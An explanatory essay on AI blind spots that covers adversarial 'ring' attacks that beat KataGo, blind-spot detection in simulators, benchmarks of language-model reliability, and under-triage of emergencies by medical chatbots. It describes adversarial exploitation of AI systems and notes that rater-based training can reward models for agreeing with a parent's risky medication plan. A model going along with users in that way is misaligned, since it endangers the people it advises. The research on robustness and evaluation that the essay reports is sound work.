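In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such positions by training a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker started with a random network and played against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need to see its parameters. An attacker that always lost would have learned slowly, so they started it against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

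The first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when ending the game meant losing under those rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This attacker found a weakness in how KataGo plays.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a ring, then surrounds the group and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often the estimate falls sharply only one move before the capture. These positions are unknown unknowns. They also form a blind spot, because they share a describable property and the error recurs.

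Each step of KataGo's search adds a position to its tree of continuations. With 4,096 steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. *Human games*, the project's online record, shows that he used the method to beat a top-ranked program on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

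### Why more search did not remove the weakness

Search, which looks ahead at what would follow each move, only partly corrected the network's errors. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true figure at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

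The search uses the same network to suggest which moves to try and to estimate who is winning at the end of each line. If the network still shows a comfortable win one move before the capture, lines that stop earlier will look fine, however many of them the search examines. The search has to follow the right line all the way to the capture, and the network's suggestions do little to favor that line over thousands of others.

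### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack in progress. The original attacker soon won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against one of the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps, still using ring attacks.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the repairs more thoroughly. They attacked two later KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much of this extra training. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other, and built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which every part of the board can influence every other part directly. KataGo's convolutional network mostly combined information from neighbouring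 points, which Wu had suggested might be why it misjudged large rings.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, retrained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
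| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used rings. The one that beat the May 2024 network made a larger, more oblong ring than the original, and others varied the stones inside the ring. To a human, these are minor variations on the same trick and no harder to defend against. The transformer also lost, so convolution is unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, since an agent that only plays against itself is under little pressure to explore.

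The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Protecting a program against any attacker that had stopped learning also took few resources. This makes repairs easy to overrate, because a repaired program will pass a test against an earlier attacker whether or not it has learned the general idea.

The most encouraging result since then appears in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), in which Ju, Lin and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They played 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original attack succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 24% against the mixed one. The mixed design clearly helps with known rings. But both networks had learned from human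 games instead of self-play, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so the experiment doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker that adapts to it.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved". Part of the difficulty is that rules of thumb for ordinary groups fail on rings. A group is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent holds. In a ring-shaped group, two eyes that look false by this count can keep the whole group alive. People find this odd, but they usually grasp it after a few examples.

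KataGo seems to need examples of nearly every variation, and there are a great many. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about the research, KataGo's developer listed some of the ways they differ, including the ring's size, the kind of eye it has, and whether the stones inside are alive. Each attacker probably finds one or two flaws and stops searching once it wins.

In the summer of 2026 the KataGo project released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. There seems to be no published test of these networks against a newly trained ring attacker.

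### Simulators that leave out part of the world

KataGo practises the same game it will play, but developers often train robots and self-driving cars in simulators, which leave things out. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) imagine a driving simulator without ambulances. An agent trained in it has no way of representing an ambulance, so on a real road it receives the same description of the scene with or without one, and will drive on when it should pull over.

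Their definition starts from the states that the agent can tell apart. For each such state s, let R(s) be the set of real situations that look like s to the agent, and let π(s) be the action it has learned to take. Let A(r, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation r, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one r in R(s)

A single bad case, however rare, is enough to make a situation a blind spot. This is stricter than calling a slice a blind spot when its error rate is high. An ordinary stretch of road counts as a blind spot because an ambulance might be on it, even if the agent drives correctly there 999 times in 1,000.

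The researchers wanted to predict these states so that the agent could ask for help. They used labels from an "oracle", a person or a better-equipped system that sees the real situation. The oracle can watch the agent and interrupt when it does something unacceptable (corrections), or perform the task itself while the agent compares each action with the one it would have chosen (demonstrations).

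Both kinds of label can mislead. An interruption proves that a state is a blind spot, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the state is safe. If one in 50 situations that look alike contains an ambulance, the agent has about a two-thirds chance of passing through 20 of them without meeting an ambulance. Demonstrations add a second problem, because the oracle may choose a different action even when the agent's would have been fine.

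To combine the labels, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which works without knowing the right answers:

1. Average the labels for each state to get a first guess at whether it is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, estimate how common blind spots are and how often each kind of state receives a wrong label.
3. Use those rates to revise the guesses, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle.

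Corrections never label a safe state "unacceptable", so the researchers fixed that error rate at zero. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots in unlabelled states. Because blind spots were rare, they repeated those examples in the training data, then set the threshold so that the predicted share of blind spots matched the real one. The method relies on the missing feature being correlated with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent that cannot recognise ambulances might still detect large vehicles.

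Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, with a program as the oracle. In one, the agent catches falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. They measured the predictor by its F1 score, which combines the share of real blind spots it finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect predictor scores 1. When the oracle objected only to serious mistakes, the score on unlabelled states was 0.52 with corrections and 0.27 with demonstrations. It was 0.70 or more with labels from randomly chosen states, but no real person would give feedback that way.

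The other game was a version of *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird must fly between pipes. Near copper pipes it has to stay low, but the agent can't tell copper from steel. The researchers let the agent play and ask the oracle what to do whenever the predictor raised an alarm. These are the results with the same lenient kind of oracle:

| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of the time it asks |
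|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Predictor trained on demonstrations, with harmless differences removed | −373 | 5% |
| Predictor trained on demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Predictor trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. It used the oracle efficiently, but its score of −125 is still bad. The researchers point out that a lower threshold would prevent more errors but require more questions.

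In the second row, better labels made the agent do worse than if it had never asked the oracle. An expert flies low near copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations contain few of the dangerous states that the agent gets into by flying high. Once the oracle had confirmed that the agent's different choices in the early, safe states were acceptable, almost nothing in the data indicated the danger. KataGo's self-play has a similar gap, since a record of competent play provides little information about positions that only a less competent player reaches.

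### Two causes with different remedies

A ring on the Go board and an ambulance on the road both lead to confident errors, but for different reasons. KataGo's network receives the position of every stone, so a complete ring and a broken one are different inputs. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found clearly different signals in one of the network's later layers. KataGo lacked practice with rings, and more practice has corrected most of the errors.

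More practice in the simulator would never help the driving agent, because its input is the same with and without an ambulance. Even retraining it on real roads could do harm, because if it learned to pull over, it would also do so when there was no ambulance. It needs either an input that shows the difference or a way to ask someone who can see the ambulance. A classifier that receives only an X-ray has the same problem when the right diagnosis depends on the patient's history.

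Tseng and colleagues found a weakness that is closer to the first cause, although it resembles the second. An attacker induced the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones. The "superko" rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, then prevented KataGo from making a recapture it needed. The attacker won 91% of games this way at 512 search steps. KataGo's network receives information about the superko rule, but its predictions stayed the same when KataGo's developer changed the rule in these positions. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it rarely affects the right move and the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games.

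A developer can separate the causes in the same way, by changing only the feature that matters and comparing the outputs. If the feature isn't in the input, the agent needs more information. If it is there but the output doesn't change when it should, more training examples might be enough.

### Weaknesses without a hostile opponent

The weakness may matter little in ordinary games, where nobody sets out to build rings. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited it. The 97% success rate was achieved by a program built to exploit KataGo. Like the automatic test writers that researchers now use to search for failures, such a program can show that errors exist, but not how often an ordinary user will meet them. For someone reviewing an ordinary game, KataGo's average strength is a much better guide than the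 97% figure.

The attacker exploited an error that KataGo already had. Two amateurs who produced a ring by accident and used KataGo to judge who was ahead could get the same wrong answer. KataGo has also failed on unusual positions without an opponent. One is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection from the early 1700s, in which a huge group looks ready for capture but capturing it too soon loses the fight. Wu told Go Magic that a program trained only on normal play is "basically hopeless" at it. He had to train a version of KataGo on that one position for a week, and it began to find new moves about halfway through. *Updates and a New Run*, an older post about KataGo on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, mentions large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of Go programs even in ordinary games.

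People are also more likely to consult an adviser about a strange position than a routine one, so the positions they ask about may be further from its training than those in a typical game. Unfamiliar situations can also arise without an adversary, as when an ambulance appears on the road.

An adviser's opponents, such as fraudsters facing a system that screens payments, may not even need access to it to exploit its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only against KataGo, and without any changes it won just 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. People who understood the attacker's strategy did much better, using it to beat both of those programs and FineArt, whose code is not public.

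## Uneven ability in language models that give advice

A language model answers questions about almost anything, so its ability can vary far more than that of a Go program or a simulated driver, which has only one task. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's language model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In the same month, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that models from several companies miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Language models can do much more than they could in 2023, when an experiment with consultants gave the jagged frontier its name, but their ability is still uneven.

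### A test of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), consists of tasks that most people can do without special knowledge. The name plays on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions. One prompt shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image and 228 are text only. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic.

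Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the researchers tested 18 models. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of prompts a model gets right in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it gets right in all k. Other scores cover whole families of prompts. To pass a family under "family pass^4", a model has to get all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. Under "family pass@4", one success in four attempts is enough.

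The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt and 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score like Astra's has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little.

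These scores don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong. A seed prompt qualified only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly at least once in four attempts. It also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. The test therefore excluded easy questions that all five models always got right, which are presumably most easy questions.

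The choice of panel may also have affected the ranking, in which OpenAI models have the two best scores on a single attempt. Two of the five panel models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and all five were older than the models now at the top. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the test will contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude models than for GPT models.

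People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, below the best models' accuracy on a single attempt. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers only the seed prompts. But a person with 90.8% accuracy whose mistakes were random would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. People's mistakes are probably not that random, but an average of 85.8% on such a strict measure is still no evidence that the best models are less reliable than people.

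Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. However, 58% of the test's prompts include images, so the errors are less concentrated than they first appear. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was wrong in 2.2% of its answers. If misread images caused the same share of its errors, it would be wrong on at least 2.8% of prompts with images and at most 1.4% of those without. For this model, prompts with images are too broad a category to count as a blind spot, but a narrower category, such as following a path through a picture, might be one.

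### Wrong every time or wrong now and then

An adviser with 96% accuracy may have a 4% chance of error on every question, or it may always answer 96% of questions correctly and always get the other 4% wrong. Asking each question several times can distinguish these cases. If each attempt has an independent 96% chance of success, the chance that four in a row succeed is 0.96⁴, or about 85%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.04⁴, or nearly 100%. If the same 4% of questions always fail, the share of questions answered correctly on all four attempts and the share answered correctly at least once are both 96%.

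| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 96% of the time | 96% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 4% of prompts always fail, the rest always succeed | 96% | 96% | 96% |

A user can often catch an unsteady adviser by asking the same question again in a new conversation, because the answers will differ. An adviser that always fails on certain prompts will repeat its wrong answer, and the user may take the repetition as confirmation. If those prompts share a describable property, they form a blind spot.

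In practice, researchers have to estimate these scores from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Six attempts contain 15 groups of four. If five of the six attempts succeed, five of those groups contain only successes, so the single failure lowers the prompt's estimated pass^4 from 1 to one third.

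The results of Humanity's First Exam fit neither row of the table. If Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% accuracy would give it 16 correct answers out of 16 in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It achieved this in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. But its family pass@4 was 100%, so few prompts, if any, can always fail. If all its errors fell in the remaining 7.6% of families, about 29% of its answers there would be wrong. Astra therefore seems to be inconsistent on a small set of questions and almost perfectly consistent on the rest.

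Such a set can still contain a blind spot. If a model is wrong 29% of the time on one kind of picture and 1% of the time elsewhere, that kind of picture is a blind spot, even though the model sometimes gets every question about it right. Pass@k and pass^k describe how a model behaves on individual prompts, but they don't identify what the unreliable prompts have in common.

Family pass^4 also combines two kinds of inconsistency, because a model can fail a family by giving different answers to the same prompt or by getting one of the variations wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes many examples of the second kind. Models have changed their answers when researchers reordered the information in a question, rephrased it without altering its logic, or added irrelevant details. Much of this evidence comes from models now several generations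 old, but the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

### Whether the remaining errors follow a pattern

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the errors that good models still make. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a few inputs cause most of these errors. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy.) The researchers turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in the blanks to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran three small models several times on each version and counted an error when the majority vote was wrong. On a problem about the length of a fish, the models' error rates after a vote of 16 answers were between 0.025% and 0.061%.

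On some problems, one value in one blank accounted for most of a model's errors.

| Model | Value that caused most errors | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% | The model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons for no reason |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | The model got a simple multiplication wrong |
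| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | The model got 35 × 43 wrong |

These are the clearest examples. The researchers also measured how unevenly the errors were spread over the values in each blank, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and a figure close to 1 means that nearly all the errors fall on a few of many values. Across 17 combinations of model and problem, the figure for the most uneven blank ranged from 0.21 to 0.98, and it was 0.9 or higher in six. Chance can produce high figures when there are few errors, because 20 errors cannot spread evenly over 100 names, but it is a much less likely explanation when a single value accounts for more than 80% of the errors.

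The concentration also makes rare errors cheaper to measure. To estimate an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, a researcher who picks versions at random needs about ten million of them. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method instead:

1. Fill in the blanks at random and record which values appear in the errors.
2. Make those values more likely in the next round, and repeat this for ten rounds.
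3. Estimate the error rate from the new sample, but multiply each error by the probability of that version under random sampling and divide by its probability under the new sampling.

The last step prevents focusing on difficult versions from inflating the estimate. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer versions than random sampling for the same precision. Where errors were more common and more spread out, it needed almost as many as random sampling.

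Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, emphasise how inconsistent models' errors are. Their interest was in whether future AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of zero.

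The paper's main version of this measure uses logarithms of probabilities, but the researchers found similar results with squared errors, which are easier to work out by hand. Suppose that a model picks one particular wrong option with probability p and otherwise picks the right one. Its bias² is then 2p² and its variance is 2p(1 − p). These add up to 2p, so its incoherence is

2p(1 − p) / 2p = 1 − p

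If it is wrong 29% of the time on a question, its incoherence on that question is 71%.

The tests covered graduate-level science, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. Their errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Errors were more incoherent in the longer answers, though accuracy was about the same. Among Qwen3 models, larger models made errors that were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent than those of smaller models or about equally consistent, but this trend was noisy.

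The study's conclusions from these measurements drew criticism. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, the experiments do not settle its main conclusion. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the more basic objection that incoherence is only a share of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, but it is hardly ever wrong. Under the formula 1 − p, incoherence likewise approaches 100% as errors become rare. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a model would be in a much better position than one with a large bias, and that he trusts simple measurements over thought experiments as a guide to future systems. The objection matters to someone taking advice because a high share of inconsistent errors is not reassuring unless the total error is also known.

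The two sets of findings are compatible. Kim and colleagues measured which questions a model gets wrong, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether it answers the same question consistently. A model can make nearly all its errors on a few questions and still give different answers to each of them across attempts, as Astra seems to do.

Kim and colleagues also removed much of the inconsistency before they looked for a pattern. They used a majority vote, which cancels occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes most of the time. When they increased the number of votes, the remaining errors became more concentrated. Hägele and colleagues found a corresponding effect when they averaged several answers from o4-mini. Averaging ten answers, for example, cuts the variance to about a tenth but doesn't change the bias.

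So asking an adviser the same question several times helps with unsteadiness but not with fixed failures, and it can do harm when the most common answer is wrong. Most people ask only once and are exposed to both kinds of error. It is less clear how much each kind contributes to the errors of the strongest current models, because the evidence for concentrated errors comes from small models on easy mathematics, while the evidence for growing incoherence comes mostly from 2025 models on harder tasks.

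### Questions from parents

These tests mostly have clear right answers, but advice can be right on the main point and still contain something dangerous. A 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* examined this with questions that parents and other carers might ask about children's eyesight and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The two subjects overlap because a child who struggles to see may seem inattentive. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

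The researchers screened ten model families with a 200-item test and kept the four best, which were versions of Qwen, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Two clinicians then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. They recorded whether each answer recommended the right course of action and, separately, whether it contained a serious safety failure.

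| | Answers | Right course of action | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 480 | 477 (99.4%) | 8 (1.7%) |
| Complex scenarios | 360 | 339 (94.2%) | 13 (3.6%) |

On the standard questions, only three answers recommended the wrong course of action, but eight had a safety failure. So at least five answers made the right recommendation but were unsafe. A test that scored only the recommendation would have counted these answers as successes.

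The safety failures were also clustered. All eight on the standard questions came from two groups of related prompts, and all 13 on the complex scenarios came from two underlying scenarios. The researchers had worded some prompts in the complex set to invite a risky response, for instance by putting pressure on the model. Nine of the 120 answers to these prompts had a safety failure (7.5%), compared with four of the other 240 answers (1.7%).

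This looks much more like a blind spot than scattered bad luck, but the evidence is thin. Answers to variations of one scenario are not independent, so 13 failures from two scenarios are closer to two observations than to 13. The study had too few clusters with failures to rank the models by safety. It also did not establish that scoring was equivalent in the two stages, so the rise from 1.7% to 3.6% may not mean that complex scenarios are more dangerous. To count as a blind spot, the failures would also have to recur in newly written scenarios of the same kind.

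Yesil recommends strict safeguards around high-risk subjects, such as a carer's plan to change a child's medication. These could help even before anyone has confirmed the pattern, because they only require recognising a question's subject, not predicting which answers will be wrong. They would not cover a dangerous subject that nobody had listed.

### Why ability is uneven

Language models first learn by imitation, by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, shows on a small scale how this can leave gaps in their abilities. Bhatia trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data was a million randomly scrambled boards, each followed by the moves a program used to solve it. The model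 learned to predict the next symbol in these sequences, and therefore the program's next move.

On 3,000 new random boards, the model solved all but two, almost always with exactly the moves the program would have made. But it could not solve a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to stop. The model had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so these easy boards were unknown unknowns.

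This happens because random boards are rarely easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards will usually include none. Every solution passes through a nearly solved board just before the end, but in the training data that board is only implied by the moves that lead to it, and the model had almost certainly never seen one written out as a starting position. A test on random boards wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would almost never include an easy board.

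People usually find the puzzle easier when fewer moves remain. The difficulty for this model depended far more on how often similar boards appeared in its training data, where boards with fewer moves left were rarer. KataGo's trouble with rings has a similar origin. The puzzle shows that imitation can produce uneven ability, but it does not show that imitation is why commercial language models miscount mugs, because those models learn from far more varied data and go through further training.

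Another possible explanation is the further training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with a calculation or software that has to pass tests. A developer can then run millions of attempts without anyone having to read them. Mathematics is especially suitable because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. This would help explain why models have advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming.

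No program can check in the same way whether a parent received good advice. The outcome may take months to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened with different advice. Developers therefore rely more on people's ratings of answers, which carry the raters' biases. Song and colleagues cite evidence that training on these ratings amplifies the biases. For example, if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training may reward a model for going along with a parent's plan to change a child's medication.

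Whether a program can check the answers only partly explains this unevenness, though. Humanity's First Exam consists of questions with definite answers, and a developer could easily generate millions of pictures with a known number of mugs. It also matters which checkable tasks developers choose to train on and how well the model takes in the information. If a model misreads a picture, more reasoning won't necessarily correct the mistake, which fits the small benefit that Kelly and colleagues found from longer reasoning about images. Song and colleagues discuss other possible causes within the models. One is that attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each step, may spread too thinly on complex tasks.

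These explanations lead to different expectations about which gaps will close. Models will probably get better fairly soon at counting objects and following paths in pictures, because developers can produce as many examples as they like and check the answers automatically. Advice on a child's medication is likely to improve more slowly, because clinicians have to judge the answers and may disagree.

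## A disputed case: chatbots and medical emergencies

The study of parents' questions found safety failures in too few scenarios to confirm a blind spot. A bigger dispute over the same problem began in February 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions that OpenAI had launched the month before. The main result was that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Other researchers then gave the same cases to six other models. Those models underestimated 17% of the emergencies with the original instructions, and 50% when both the patient's message and the model's answer were in ordinary prose.

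### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, described 30 medical situations in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Three doctors used medical guidelines to give each of the 60 cases a level of urgency: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

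The researchers made 16 variants of every case. They changed the patient's race and gender, and they added or left out an obstacle to getting care and a remark from a friend or relative who played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health received each variant in a new conversation, which gave 960 responses. It had to write a short explanation, choose one letter and state its confidence. These are the results for the 30 cases with a single correct level:

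| Correct level | Cases | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It also sometimes identified a danger in its explanation but ignored it in its advice. In one case, a patient with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and a blood test showed raised carbon dioxide. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues quote an explanation in which ChatGPT Health called this an early sign of poor breathing but added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure". It advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The researchers selected such explanations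 as illustrations, so these examples show how the advice went wrong but not how often this happened.

The remarks from friends and relatives had a large statistical effect but made little practical difference. In the borderline cases, where the doctors accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. Of the 40 changes in total, only 21 were towards less urgent care, and 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below both acceptable levels. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the remarks made no detectable difference.

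### Two illnesses behind the 52%

Only four cases had D as the single correct answer, and they covered two illnesses. ChatGPT Health wrongly chose C in 28 of 32 responses about asthma (88%) and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis (16%), a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The combined error rate, 33 of 64 (52%), is far from the rate for either illness.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four with textbook signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. If the main test had included these, the headline figure would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. (The extra test took place more than two weeks after the first, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.)

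The 16 variants don't make up for having so few illnesses. The same reviewer pointed out that if the variations hardly affected the answers, the researchers had not run 960 independent tests, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed. They also dropped a title about "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" after another reviewer objected that they had tested only one product.

Two reviewers doubted that the prompts resembled what patients write, and one of them suggested letting the system answer freely. The researchers kept the letter answers because they need no interpretation. They argued that the real error rate was probably higher than 52%, since patients give less complete information than the written cases did. This is plausible, but they had not tested it. The system's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the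 gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between cases.

OpenAI objected to the format too. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, the company said that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. The study's format does differ from ordinary use, but the objection is not evidence that ChatGPT Health recognises more emergencies in a conversation.

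### The same cases in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the format matters. The first version, from March, concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance. The October version withdraws this as a general claim because a second study suggested the opposite.

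In the first study, five models answered questions about 17 new cases, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models were right 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and answered freely. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it in every run when they could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. However, the researchers had changed the general instructions and the answer format together, so they could not tell which change had raised the overall score.

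The second study used the original 60 cases, without the remarks, obstacles or changes of race and gender. It tested six models on every combination of two wordings of the patient's message and two kinds of answer. Two language models acted as judges and converted the free-text answers to letters.

| Patient's message | Model's answer | Right, all 60 cases | Too low, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
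| Original wording | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The four emergencies make up less than 7% of the cases. The error rate on them tripled between the first row and the third, while overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points.

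### Why free text scored worse

Every free-text answer that the judges scored too low received a C. The researchers read these answers and found that the models had generally not told the patients to wait a day or two. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they usually chose C. They still often disagreed. One counted 3 of the 12 answers to this case as emergency advice, and the other counted 6. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

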